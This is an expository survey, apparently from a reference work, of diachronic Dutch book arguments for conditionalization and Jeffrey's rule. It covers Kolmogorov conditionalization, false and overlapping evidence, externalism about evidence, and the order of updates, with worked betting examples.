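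The convex-hull approach also covers agents who have no credence in their evidence, so Lewis's bookmaker can't sell them his tickets. For example, a doctor might always respond in the same way to a certain look in a patient's face without being able to describe it. Pettigrew's *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) shows that such an agent is open to a sure loss unless her credences can be extended to the missing propositions so that her plan is to conditionalize on them. To avoid a sure loss, the doctor therefore has to update *as if* she had held a prior opinion about the look and conditionalized on it.

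### Rules that respond at random

The convex-hull condition also gives the exact requirement for a rule with a random element, which Lewis's argument has to exclude.

Suppose that after learning Eⱼ the agent may adopt any of several credence functions, each assigning Eⱼ probability 1, and that nobody can bet on which one it will be. Each function is listed with its own weight. By the same steps as before, P(Eⱼ) is the sum of the weights for the responses to Eⱼ, and P(H & Eⱼ) is the sum of those weights, each multiplied by the corresponding credence in H. Dividing the second sum by the first gives P(H|Eⱼ) as a weighted average of her possible new credences in H. She is safe from a sure loss if, for each piece of evidence, *some* weighted average of her possible responses equals her earlier conditional credences, using the same weights for every proposition.

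The doctor who tosses a coin between 0.4 and 0.8 after a positive result is therefore safe, if she conditionalizes after a negative one and becomes certain of whichever result she gets. With equal weights, the average is 0.6. She would also be safe tossing a coin between 0.5 and 0.8. Those responses average 0.65 by the coin's chances, but weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give 0.6, and the coin's actual chances don't matter as long as nobody bets on the toss. If she tossed a coin between 0.4 and 0.5, however, every average would be below 0.6. The bookmaker could buy a $1 ticket on infection from her for no more than 50 cents after a positive result, and she would lose at least 5 cents once he had spread the loss over both results.

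Even an extreme rule can avoid a sure loss. Suppose a doctor responded to every positive result by becoming either certain that the patient was infected or certain that he was not, depending on the toss. She would be safe from a sure loss because averaging the two possible responses with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives her conditional credences. A defender of conditionalization needs an extra premise to exclude her rule, either that random plans are not allowed or that bets on the toss are available.

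With such a market, the doctor is no longer protected from a sure loss. The bookmaker can use "the test is positive and the coin lands heads" as the evidence in Lewis's construction. If she thinks the coin has nothing to do with infection, her credence in infection given that evidence is 0.6, and her credence in the evidence is 0.25. If she plans to adopt 0.4 on heads, she loses 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 cents. To avoid this loss, she must adopt 0.6 after a positive test whichever way the coin lands.

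### Evidence with prior probability zero

Lewis's theorem and the ratio formula both require P(E) to be positive, and exact measurements violate this requirement. Suppose the doctor is waiting for the level of some substance in a blood sample, on a scale from 0 to 1, and regards every level as equally likely. Her credence that the level is between 0.70 and 0.71 is 0.01, and her credence that it is between 0.700 and 0.701 is 0.001. Her credence that it is exactly 0.7 can't exceed her credence in any interval containing 0.7, however narrow, so it must be 0. If she then learned that the level was exactly 0.7, she would have to divide 0 by 0 to apply the ratio formula.

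Rescorla points out that statisticians, economists and robot designers constantly use models in which an agent learns the exact value of a continuous quantity, though he has some sympathy with the objection that nobody may ever learn an exact value, because real instruments have a margin of error. Vann McGee had proved a theorem and converse in 1994 for evidence with probability zero, but only for finite partitions, so his result doesn't cover a continuous quantity, which has infinitely many possible values.

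Rescorla turns to the theory of conditional probability that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, which considers the agent's responses to all the possible readings at once. Let r(x) be the credence in infection that the doctor plans to adopt on learning that the level is x. Kolmogorov's central condition, the integral formula, compares this plan with credences she already has. In her case it says that for any range G of levels,

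P(infected and level in G) = ∫ r(x) dx, taken over G.

The left side is an ordinary credence from this morning. The right side adds up her planned credences over the range, each weighted by how likely she thinks the corresponding level is. Suppose that for every t, her morning credence in "infected, with a level of at most t" is t²/2. The plan r(x) = x fits, because the integral of x from 0 to t is t²/2. So if she learns that the level is 0.7, her credence in infection should be 0.7, which the ratio formula could not supply. In effect, the martingale condition has to hold within every range of levels as well as overall.

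Rescorla calls the resulting norm Kolmogorov Conditionalization. It requires an agent to update by a plan that satisfies the integral formula for every proposition and gives her coherent credences after every reading. For a finite partition whose members all have positive credence, it reduces to ordinary conditionalization. Rescorla proves that an agent who violates the norm when she could satisfy it is open to a diachronic Dutch book.

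Suppose the doctor plans to adopt x − 0.2 instead of x as her probability of infection when the level x is above 0.5. In the morning she agrees to buy a $1 ticket on infection for x dollars if the level is above 0.5. She regards this as fair because, by the integral formula, the price she expects to pay equals the payout she expects to receive. If the level is above 0.5, the bookmaker buys the ticket back at her new price and makes 20 cents. As before, he adds a side bet, selling her for 10 cents a ticket that pays 20 cents if the level is above 0.5, so she loses 10 cents whatever the level is.

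Rescorla proves the converse, that an agent who obeys the norm is safe even from a weak Dutch book, which is a set of acceptable bets with a positive probability of a loss and zero probability of a gain. The proof follows the finite one, with integrals in place of sums. In the morning, the expected value of her planned afternoon bets is the average of the expected values she will assign to them in the afternoon, and none of those is negative.

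The integral formula does not determine her response to every reading. If she followed r(x) = x everywhere except at exactly 0.7, where she planned to have credence 0.1, every integral would stay the same. A bookmaker could profit only if the level turned out to be exactly 0.7, and she is certain that it won't. Rescorla concludes that betting considerations can't constrain conditional probabilities any further, and that anyone who wants a unique answer at each reading needs a different kind of reason.

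The answer can also depend on what else the agent might have learned. Suppose someone picks a point at random on the surface of a globe, and you learn that it lies on a certain great circle through the poles. How confident should you be that it is within 30 degrees of the equator? If you were going to learn which great circle through the poles the point lies on, the answer is 1/2, because these circles are closer together near the poles and so points near the equator get more weight. If you were going to learn the point's distance from this particular circle, and it turned out to be zero, the answer is 1/3, because all parts of the circle count equally. In Kolmogorov's theory both answers are correct, each for its own learning situation, but some philosophers object to this relativity.

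Rescorla's theorems assume that credences are countably additive, meaning that the additivity axiom also holds for infinite lists of mutually exclusive propositions. Philosophers dispute this assumption. Even under this assumption, some artificial sets of initial credences admit no plan that meets all of Kolmogorov's conditions. An agent who starts with such credences must either be open to a sure loss or, after some readings, have credences that violate countable additivity. Rescorla advises against starting with them and says that the cases that arise in practice always admit a suitable plan.

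## Evidence that is false, overlapping or misidentified

People often learn in ways that don't fit Lewis's premise that an agent will learn the one true member of a partition. In some of these cases Lewis's four bets no longer guarantee a loss, and in others a bookmaker can guarantee that someone who conditionalizes loses money.

### Certainty about something false

Rescorla uses the term "misplaced certainty" for giving credence 1 to a falsehood. Scientists update on meter readings, carbon dates and interest rates, and they can get any of these wrong. A defender of Lewis might restrict evidence to propositions about the agent's present experience, such as "it looks to me as if the needle points to 7". Rescorla replies that people are arguably fallible about their experience too, and that scientists don't use such propositions as data outside some parts of psychology.

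Suppose a clerk swaps two reports, and the doctor becomes certain that her patient's test was positive when it was negative. (In a medical false positive, by contrast, the test is positive but the patient is not infected.) As before, she plans to adopt 0.4 after a positive result, where conditionalization requires 0.6. The bookmaker believes the same report, so he buys his afternoon ticket from her for 40 cents.

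She paid 70 cents for her morning tickets. When the swap is discovered, she collects 60 cents on the ticket that pays if the test is negative, and she has the 40 cents from the afternoon. If the patient isn't infected, she gains 30 cents overall. If the patient is infected, she owes a dollar on the afternoon ticket and loses 70 cents overall. The opposite mistake also breaks the guarantee, because a bookmaker who wrongly thinks the test was negative makes no afternoon trade.

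One response is to count only the possibilities that the doctor still takes seriously. After reading the report, she is certain that the test was positive and therefore that the four bets will lose her 10 cents. Staffel and De Bona (2023), in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, call this restriction "pseudo-factivity". They acknowledge that it might be enough for someone who judges rationality purely from the agent's own point of view. But a sensible agent knows that she is sometimes certain of falsehoods, even if she can't tell which. She may wonder whether conditionalizing is a good policy given those mistakes, and an argument that leaves them out can't settle that.

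### Bets that work even if the evidence is false

*An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* shows that the bookmaker can still guarantee a loss if he changes the afternoon bet. Staffel and De Bona explain that he makes that bet conditional on E as well. In the doctor's case, he buys a $1 ticket on infection for 40 cents, and the sale is cancelled if the test was actually negative.

If the doctor is certain that the test was positive, she thinks the extra clause will never apply, so her price is still 40 cents. If she is certain that it was negative, she expects the sale to be cancelled and doesn't object to agreeing to it. The bookmaker can therefore make the same offer whichever result is reported. The table shows her payoffs in cents.

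| | Positive, infected | Positive, not infected | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the three morning tickets | −70 | −70 | −70 |
| What the morning tickets pay | +120 | +20 | +60 |
| Afternoon sale | +40 − 100 | +40 | off |
| Net result | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The columns depend only on what is true of the test and the patient, so the bettor loses 10 cents whatever she believes about the test and whether or not the clerk swapped the reports. The converse theorem also holds when evidence can be false. A set of bets that guaranteed a conditionalizer a loss whether her evidence was true or false would guarantee her a loss when it was true, and Skyrms had already proved that no set of bets can do that.

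Pettigrew derives the same result from the convex-hull condition, which allows any world to occur together with any of the agent's later credences. Here the bookmaker sells the doctor the bundle of three morning tickets and buys it back for less, at the same price whichever result she is then certain of, so it doesn't matter whether she is right about the test. Pettigrew points out that Rescorla's bets also need only one later offer, whatever the agent's state of mind. Lewis's bookmaker, by contrast, needs to know which report arrived. Pettigrew also drops Rescorla's assumption that the propositions the agent might become certain of cover every possibility, and requires only that they exclude one another.

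Both theorems assume the agent's certainty. They don't show that she should have become certain, and often she shouldn't have. Suppose the doctor knows that the clerk reports the wrong result one time in ten. In the morning, her credence that the test is positive, given a positive report, is 0.9. If she plans to be certain of a positive test when she reads such a report, a bookmaker can use Lewis's original construction against her, with the positive report as the evidence. Her credence that she will get a positive report is 0.5, so she loses 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 cents on a $1 ticket. Someone with opinions about how reports go wrong should therefore condition on the report and remain unsure of the result.

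Rescorla argues, as quoted by Staffel and De Bona, that even if a scientist should not have become certain of her data, we can still ask how well she adjusts her other credences to them. A referee had suggested to Rescorla that scientists who conditionalize on fallible data are only treating the data as true for certain purposes. Rescorla replies that some ways of adjusting one's other credences to such an idealization are better than others, so a rule is still needed.

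### Exact measurements that may be wrong

*Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (Rescorla 2023) extends the result to false evidence with prior probability zero, such as a mistaken reading of a continuous quantity. The doctor from the earlier example should have credence x in infection on learning that a blood level is x, but she plans to adopt x − 0.2 for levels above 0.5. Suppose a faulty instrument makes her certain that the level is 0.6 when it is 0.8.

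The morning bets are the same as before. In the afternoon the bookmaker offers to buy back her $1 ticket on infection for 20 cents less than the true level in dollars, but only if that level is above 0.5. Since she is certain that the level is 0.6, she expects to receive 40 cents, which is her new price. But the true level also set the morning price, so she pays 80 cents and receives 60. She would have lost the same 20 cents whatever reading she had believed, and the side bet again spreads the loss over the lower levels.

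In Rescorla's earlier theorem, the bookmaker learned the truth about the evidence along with the agent. Here he becomes certain of whatever she becomes certain of, whether true or false, so he still has no advantage over her.

The extension has a limitation that does not arise with two possible test results. The doctor can use her plan only if it leaves her certain of the reading she has just accepted. Rescorla calls such a plan "proper". In some infinite learning situations, no plan that satisfies the integral formula is proper. In one such situation, the agent would learn, for every countable set of levels, whether it contains the true level. Any plan that satisfied the formula would then leave her, at almost every level, with credence 0 in the level she had just learned. Rescorla sets these cases aside because no mind remotely like ours could take in uncountably many answers at once.

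In more ordinary cases, the formula may force a plan to fail only at readings with a total probability of zero. If evidence were always true, the agent could ignore these readings because she would be certain never to get one. But if her evidence can be false, she may be certain that the true level is not among these readings and still suspect that an evil demon will convince her that it is. Rescorla finds this disappointing, but shows that a usable plan exists in the standard statistical set-up, where one quantity describes the state of the world and another describes the data.

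Alexander Meehan and Snow Zhang argue that improper plans are open to a Dutch book even when the evidence is true, unless the plans fail only with probability zero. Their result depends on a broader definition of the bets a bookmaker may offer. Rescorla objects that this definition allows bets whose outcome the bookmaker may be unable to detect, in which case he would never collect his winnings.

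### Overlapping evidence

In all these cases, the things the agent might learn exclude one another. Gallow shows in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that conditionalizing can itself lead to a sure loss without this condition.

Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, 1, 2 and 3, and an agent will learn either "1 or 2" or "2 or 3", and nothing more. If world 2 is actual, both propositions are true. Her credence in world 2 is 1/3 now and will rise to 1/2 if she conditionalizes on either proposition. A bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on world 2 from her today for 33⅓ cents and sells her one tomorrow for 50 cents. The payouts cancel, so she loses 16⅔ cents. He doesn't need to know what she learned, since her price is the same in both cases.

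She can't avoid the problem by raising her credence in advance. If she raises her credence in world 2 to 1/2 now, with 1/4 in each of the others, conditionalizing will take it to 2/3. If she starts at 2/3, she will end at 4/5. Matthias Hild, who described such cases in 1998, noted that conditionalizing will leave her credence unchanged only if she is already certain that world 2 is actual or certain that it is not.

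Gallow thinks overlapping evidence is common. For example, someone may learn how a natural experiment turned out when, for all she knew, she might have learned nothing about it. Learning nothing is compatible with every outcome, so the two possible pieces of evidence overlap. In other cases, an observation counts as evidence only if some background theory is true.

Defenders of Lewis's argument could limit its conclusion to partitions, but Gallow argues that it would then lend no support to conditionalization as a general rule. In one example, an experimenter has hidden an object that is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and three people have the same credences about it.

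- Ann knows that she will learn its colour.
- Carl knows that he will learn its shape.
- Beth knows that she will learn either that it is green or that it is a sphere.

Ann and Carl each face a partition, so by Lewis's argument Ann should conditionalize if she learns "green", and Carl should if he learns "sphere". If the right response to evidence depends only on one's earlier credences and the evidence, Beth should respond to "green" as Ann does and to "sphere" as Carl does. But "green" and "sphere" overlap, and a bookmaker can exploit Beth if she responds like this. So either the right response to a piece of evidence also depends on what else one might have learned, or a rational person can be open to a sure loss. Conditionalization, as philosophers usually state it, ignores what else one might have learned. Gallow concludes that its defenders must reject the premise that a plan open to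 a sure loss is irrational, and so cannot use Lewis's argument.

### Conditioning on having learned

A natural reply is that the agent in the three-world case has conditioned on the wrong proposition. She should condition on having *learned* "1 or 2", which is stronger than "1 or 2" itself. She will learn exactly one of "1 or 2" and "2 or 3", so "I learn '1 or 2'" and "I learn '2 or 3'" form a partition even though the propositions she might learn overlap.

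The familiar example is the Monty Hall puzzle. A prize is behind one of three doors, and a contestant has picked door 2. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens door 1 or door 3 and always reveals an empty space. If he opens door 3, she learns that the prize is behind door 1 or door 2. If the prize is behind door 1, he had to open door 3. If it is behind door 2, he had a choice. Let q be the probability that he opens door 3 when the prize is behind door 2. Then

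P(door 2 | he opens door 3) = (q/3) / (1/3 + q/3) = q / (1 + q),

and by the same reasoning her credence in door 2 if he opens door 1 should be (1 − q) / (2 − q).

| How the host chooses if the prize is behind door 2 | Credence in door 2 if he opens door 3 | Credence in door 2 if he opens door 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always opens door 3 (q = 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin (q = 1/2) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
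| Always opens door 1 (q = 0) | 0 | 1/2 |

Learning that the prize is behind door 1 or door 2 can thus justify any credence in door 2 from 0 to 1/2, depending on how the host chooses what to reveal. The contestant who moves to 1/2 whichever door he opens is treating him as if he always favoured both door 3 and door 1. If he chooses by tossing a coin, her credence should stay at 1/3, so the bookmaker who wanted to trade on a rise makes no profit.

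Gallow derives the same range of safe responses without assuming that the agent has any opinion about how her evidence is selected. He divides the overlap into two parts, assigns one to each possible lesson, and treats her as conditionalizing on the resulting partition. Any division protects her from a sure loss on bets about where the prize is. The betting argument therefore limits her to the pairs of credences that the two formulas give for some value of q, and which pair is right depends on her opinion of the host.

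The reply solves the puzzle as long as the contestant can see which door the host has opened. But it works as a general defence of Lewis's argument only if everyone who learns something also learns that this is all she has learned. Lewis got something close to this by assuming that the agent's evidence describes her course of experience in full detail. Gallow finds that implausible for people. Someone who looks at the night sky may learn that Orion is visible, but she doesn't learn that exactly 1,157 stars are in her visual field. An ideal observer might learn this, but a person who hasn't counted the stars would be irrational to become certain of the number, even if she happened to be right.

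Gallow also argues that in the hidden-object case, the reply only moves the overlap to an earlier stage. Beth had to find out somehow that she would learn either "green" or "sphere", perhaps from a friend who had already seen the object. The friend might instead have told her that she would learn either "green" or "blue". These two messages also overlap, since both are true if she will learn "green".

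### Not knowing what one's evidence is

Externalists about evidence hold that a person can have evidence without being in a position to know exactly what it is. Internalists deny this. Gallow takes an example from Timothy Williamson, in which someone glimpses a distant clock with no markings on its face.

In a simplified version, the clock has a single hand, which is equally likely to point to any of the sixty minutes, and the observer can place it to within one minute. If the hand is at 20, her evidence is that it is at 19, 20 or 21. If it is at 21, her evidence is that it is at 20, 21 or 22. Suppose she knows this about her eyesight, and the hand is at 20. If she also knew exactly what her evidence was, she could pick the middle value and be certain that the hand was at 20. A glimpse surely isn't enough to make her certain, so the externalist concludes that she doesn't know exactly what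 her evidence is.

If this observer conditionalizes, she always leans toward the wrong answer about whether the minute is odd or even. When the hand is at 20, she gives credence 1/3 each to 19, 20 and 21, so she has credence 2/3 that the minute is odd. When the hand is at 21, she has credence 2/3 that the minute is even. A bookmaker could sell her a $1 ticket on whichever answer she favours for 66⅔ cents, and the ticket would always lose.

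Gallow argues that the bookie does not need to know the observer's evidence better than she does. He only has to be *disposed* to make the right offer, just as she is disposed to adopt the right credences. A person can be disposed to get a headache from some ingredient without being able to tell when he has eaten it. An internalist might respond that the observer could work out what her evidence is by noticing which credences she is inclined to adopt. The externalist's description of the case is correct only if she is unsure of her own credences as well as her evidence, or fails to draw the inference.

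The same question arises about accuracy. Suppose we penalize a credence by the square of its distance from 1 if the proposition is true, or from 0 if it is false. To calculate a plan's expected penalty by her present credences, the agent takes each thing she might learn, multiplies the probability that she will learn it by the expected penalty given that she has, and adds the results. Each product is smallest when her new credences equal her present ones conditional on *having learned* that thing. Miriam Schoenfield's "Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy" (2017) uses an argument of this kind to show that the plan with the best expected accuracy is to condition on having learned E, as Hild had also recommended. This can differ from conditioning on E when the evidence may be false or may overlap with other things the agent might have learned. Rescorla cites Schoenfield's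 result as showing that accuracy arguments for conditionalization work only if the agent is certain that whatever she becomes certain of will be true.

If the doctor with the unreliable clerk becomes certain of a reported positive result, her expected penalty is 0.1, because she will be completely wrong one time in ten. If she adopts a credence of 0.9 instead, her expected penalty falls to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.09. The difference is much larger in the clock case. If the observer conditions on having learned "19, 20 or 21", she will be certain that the hand is at 20 and will be right every time.

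The externalist can hardly accept that as advice, since the observer's glimpse was supposed to leave 19 and 21 open. Gallow objects that the rule is incompatible with the cases it is meant to cover, because if it is rational for the observer to be certain that she has learned "19, 20 or 21", then "19, 20 or 21" was not the strongest proposition her experience entitled her to be certain of.

Externalists have responded to this conflict in several other ways. Williamson keeps ordinary conditionalization and denies that a sure loss over time shows that a person's beliefs are irrational. In a 2014 discussion of a relative of the Monty Hall puzzle, Aaron Bronfman argues that an agent who may not know what she knows should depart from conditionalization. In "Updating for Externalists" (2021), Gallow also rejects conditionalization for externalists, and defends a replacement because anyone whose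 learning dispositions maximize expected accuracy will follow it. In "Externalism and Exploitability" (2020), Nilanjan Das takes the conflict with externalism as a reason to doubt that diachronic Dutch books can justify any updating rule.

Pablo Zendejas Medina's "Just As Planned" (2023) places the fault in the step from making a plan to carrying it out. In the clock case, the best plan is to be certain of 20 if the evidence is "19, 20 or 21". But after the glimpse, the observer can't tell whether that instruction or the one for the next minute along applies to her. Zendejas Medina argues that an externalist should therefore reject the usual requirement to carry out earlier plans, and offers new arguments for conditionalization that allow a person to be unsure what her evidence is. Horowitz similarly objects to judging responses to evidence by the results of planning them. If either is right,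 Schoenfield's result identifies the best plan for the observer to make, but does not settle what she should believe after the glimpse.

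## Updating on uncertain evidence

In the theorems so far, the agent responds to evidence by becoming certain of it, even if it is false. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1965 that people often learn something without becoming certain of anything. In his example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It seems to be red, but in that light it could be green or blue. Weisberg, in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, adds the question of whether the cloth is her own sock or her roommate's. Suppose her credences are these:

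| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before the glimpse | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Credence after the glimpse | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Credence that the sock is hers, given the colour | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

She can't get from the first row to the second by conditionalizing on a proposition about the colour. Learning "red" would raise her credence in red to 1, and learning "red or green" would lower her credence in blue to 0.

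### Is there a certain observation underneath?

A defender of conditionalization can reply that the observer did become certain that the cloth looked a particular way to her. Suppose she had thought beforehand that the cloth would look exactly like that with probability 0.28 if red, 0.08 if green and 0.03 if blue. Conditionalizing on the look would then give her probabilities of 0.7 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.1 for blue.

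Jeffrey denied that there has to be any such proposition. She probably can't describe the look precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones, and she had no opinion about it before the candle was lit. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, call it forced, unrealistic or impossible to assign earlier probabilities to many kinds of sensory experience. We can invent probabilities like 0.28, 0.08 and 0.03 for any shift of this kind, so the arithmetic shows only that she could have reached her new credences by conditionalizing, not that she did.

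Another proposition she might learn for certain is a fact about her own mind, such as "my credence in red is now 0.7". Skyrms describes two conditions under which conditionalizing on this fact has the right effect. First, her earlier credence in red, given that her later credence in it would be 0.7, must be 0.7. Second, once she supposes that the cloth is red (or that it isn't), also supposing that she will have this later credence must not change her credence that the sock is hers. But this solves a slightly different problem from Jeffrey's, since he supposed that the observer learns nothing for certain, about herself or about the cloth. He later built a general view, radical probabilism, on the idea that learning never has to end in certainty.

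### Jeffrey's rule

The glimpse tells her something about the colour of the cloth, but nothing about how its colour bears on whose sock it is. So she should keep the last row of the table as it was. This is rigidity, the feature that Yablo found in ordinary conditionalization, now without certainty. With P for her credences before the glimpse and Q for those after it, rigidity over a partition E₁, …, Eₙ means that, for every proposition H and every Eᵢ,

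Q(H|Eᵢ) = P(H|Eᵢ).

By the probability axioms, Q(H) is the sum of Q(H|Eᵢ) × Q(Eᵢ) over the whole partition. Substituting her old conditional credences for the new ones gives Jeffrey's rule:

Q(H) = P(H|E₁) × Q(E₁) + … + P(H|Eₙ) × Q(Eₙ).

Before the glimpse, her credence that the sock was hers was 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.43. After it, the rule gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.67. If the glimpse had raised her credence in one colour to 1, the rule would have reduced to conditionalization. The rule also applies to the earlier case of the vase in dim light, where the new credences in "green", "blue" and "some other colour" are 0.99, 0.01 and 0.

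Jeffrey's rule also implies rigidity. Applying the rule to "H and Eᵢ" gives Q(H & Eᵢ) = P(H|Eᵢ) × Q(Eᵢ), and dividing by Q(Eᵢ) gives Q(H|Eᵢ) = P(H|Eᵢ). Someone whose new credences obey the axioms can break Jeffrey's rule only by changing a credence conditional on some Eᵢ, and a bookmaker can exploit that change.

### Betting on a change in conditional credences

Armendt constructed such trades in *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?* (1980). ("Probability kinematics" is Jeffrey's name for his method.) Suppose the observer plans to lower her credence that the sock is hers, given that it is red, from 0.8 to 0.6, whatever the glimpse does to her credences about the colour. Before the glimpse, the bookmaker sells her a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if the sock is hers, with a full refund if it isn't red. After the glimpse, he buys a ticket on the same terms from her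 for 60 cents. If the sock is red, the payouts cancel and she has lost 20 cents. If it isn't, both sides get their money back.

To make her lose in either case, he also sells her a side ticket for 3 cents before the glimpse. It pays 10 cents if the sock is red, so overall she loses 13 cents if it is red and 3 cents if it isn't.

The bookmaker has to know in advance that the glimpse will bear on the colour and that her plan will lower this conditional credence. When he trades, he doesn't need to know the colour or how confident she has become that it is red, but someone has to establish the colour before the tickets can pay out.

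The bets become more complicated if the glimpse determines whether she moves up or down. Suppose she plans to move from 0.8 to 0.6 if her new credence in red is at most one half, and to 0.9 if it is higher. The bookmaker can no longer sell her the first ticket at 80 cents and count on buying it back for less. Armendt instead has him sell her a ticket that stands only if both the sock is red and her later credence in red is at most one half. If her credence ends up that low, he buys the ordinary refundable ticket from her at 60 cents.

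To price the new ticket, she needs credences about her future credences, which Lewis's bets did not require. Suppose she has credence 0.1 that the sock is red and her final credence in red will be at most one half. The bookmaker can then sell her, for 1 cent, a side ticket that pays 10 cents if both are true. Overall, she will lose 11 cents if both are true and 1 cent otherwise.

The construction also requires the new ticket to have the same price as the plain one, 80 cents. It has that price only if, supposing that the sock is red, her probability for whose it is does not depend on how confident she will be that it is red. Armendt finds such independence plausible for most propositions. For example, if someone is watching a series of coin tosses, the probability of heads on the tenth toss, given that the coin is fair, is one half no matter how confident she is after nine tosses that it is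 fair.

But independence can fail, for example when H is "the candle is burning brightly". If the cloth is red, a strong impression of red suggests good light, so after such an impression she should raise her credence in H given "red". This violates rigidity, but the bookmaker can't exploit it, because the same connection would already affect her price for the earlier ticket. Armendt therefore limits the conclusion to propositions that are independent in this sense.

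### A second look in better light

Skyrms's 1987 argument, which he summarizes in *Coherence*, adds a later observation that removes the uncertainty. In his example, someone sees a jellybean in dim light and is then told its true colour, and the question is how her opinion of its flavour should change. Skyrms requires her final credences to depend only on her initial ones and the announced colour, so the glimpse adds nothing once she knows the colour. This requirement rules out cases in which she also tasted the jellybean.

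In the sock example, the later observation might be a look in daylight. By Lewis's theorem, applied from before the glimpse to the look in daylight, if the sock turns out to be red, her final credence that it is hers must be 0.8. By the same theorem, applied from just after the glimpse, that final credence must equal her credence by candlelight that the sock is hers given that it is red. So this conditional credence must also be 0.8, and rigidity follows.

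Suppose that by candlelight her conditional credence given red is 0.6 instead, but she still plans to adopt 0.8 if daylight shows the sock to be red. Her candlelight credence in red is 0.7, so Lewis's bets cost her 14 cents on a $1 ticket (0.2 × 0.7), whatever the sock's colour. The bookmaker has to know her candlelight prices and later learn the true colour, but he doesn't have to offer bets on her future credences.

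But if the agent departs from the rule only after certain glimpses, the bookie may never be able to trade, and she will break even. To guarantee a profit, he must sell her a ticket in advance on her having one of those glimpses, which requires her to have a credence about her own future credences. Skyrms shows that if she has such credences and gives positive probability to breaking the rule, she is open to an unconditional Dutch book.

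Gallow notes that Skyrms's argument needs a further premise to cover someone who only ever gets the dim glimpse. The premise is that if a rule would lead to a sure loss with the second observation, a rational person wouldn't use it without one. Armendt's argument doesn't need this premise, but it does require the person to have credences about their future credences.

Skyrms also proved a converse, that someone who follows Jeffrey's rule in this two-stage situation is safe if her strategy is "catholic", meaning that the dim light might leave her with any distribution of non-zero credences over the colours. Jeffrey's rule alone would not protect her, because if every glimpse she might have would raise her credence in red, a bookmaker could buy a ticket on red from her today and sell it back for more tomorrow. Her credences about the colours must also meet the convex-hull condition. If they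 do, rigidity ensures that the same weights work for every other proposition.

### When the shifts don't share a partition

Both arguments assume that every possible experience bears on the same partition. If she might have either a glimpse that raises her credence in "red or green" or one that raises her credence in "green or blue", Jeffrey's rule will raise her credence in green in both cases. By Gallow's overlap result, people who follow the rule then also face a sure loss.

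An experience may also fail to fix credences over any obvious partition. Weisberg describes van Fraassen's example of a soldier, Judy Benjamin, who parachutes into a field with four equal quadrants and gives each a credence of 1/4. Her base tells her by radio that, if she is in the north, the odds are three to one that she is in the east. That fixes a conditional credence but not her credence that she is in the north. If she leaves that at 1/2, her credence becomes 3/8 for the northeast and 1/8 for the northwest. A rule for changing credences as little as possible, as measured by relative entropy, instead lowers her credence in "north" to about 0.47. She can't use Jeffrey's rule to choose between the two results, because she would have to settle her new credence in "north" before applying it.

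### The order of two updates

Something similar happens when two experiences fix credences in A and in B but not in their combinations. Suppose A is "the butler was at home" and B is "the cook was at home", and two blurry photographs take each credence to 0.6. Applying Jeffrey's rule first to one and then to the other gives these results:

| | A and B | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
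| Start | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Set B to 0.6 | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Then set A to 0.6 | 0.415 | 0.185 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| *Reverse order:* set A to 0.6 | 0.360 | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.240 |
| Then set B to 0.6 | 0.415 | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.200 |

In the first order, her final credence is 0.6 in A and about 0.615 in B. In the reverse order, it is about 0.615 in A and 0.6 in B. The servants tend to be at home together, so raising one credence also raises the other, and whichever credence she sets first ends up above 0.6.

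Critics have long objected that the order of the evidence shouldn't matter. Weisberg reports Marc Lange's reply that reversing the numbers does not reverse the experiences. Suppose your credence that a raven is black starts at 1/2, falls to 1/10 at a first glance and rises to 9/10 at a second. The first glance must have suggested fairly clearly that the raven was not black, and the second very clearly that it was. Reversing the numbers would require different glances, a first that suggested black and a second that counted strongly against it. The same is true of the photographs. The butler's photograph moves the odds on A from 1 to 1.5 if it comes first, but if it comes second the odds are already 13 to 12, so a less persuasive photograph is enough to bring them to 1.5.

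The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method of "virtual evidence" uses the strength of the photograph itself as its input. The user states how many times more probable the evidence would be if A were true than if A were false, and multiplies the odds on A by this likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 1.5 for each photograph, the credences in the table become 0.429, 0.190, 0.190 and 0.190, so A and B both end at about 0.619. The order of the photographs does not affect the result, because numbers can be multiplied in any order.

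For a single update, the two methods agree once we convert one method's input into the other's. The shift in the cloth example corresponds to likelihoods in the ratio 28 to 8 to 3. But Jeffrey's input is her final credence, which already reflects her earlier beliefs, while Pearl's input excludes them. Confusing the two inputs can reverse the effect of the evidence. If her credence in A is 0.9 and a photograph "supports A at 60 per cent", setting her credence to 0.6 lowers it, but multiplying her odds by 0.6/0.4 raises it to about 0.93.

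Hartry Field had suggested in 1978 that each experience should contribute a fixed amount in this way. Weisberg reports a later proof by Carl Wagner that only Field's proposal makes Jeffrey's rule indifferent to the order of experiences. (Jeffrey made a mistake of his own about this. According to Wagner (2021), in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"*, his method for making successive updates commute contained a subtle error, which he learned how to fix but never discussed in print.)

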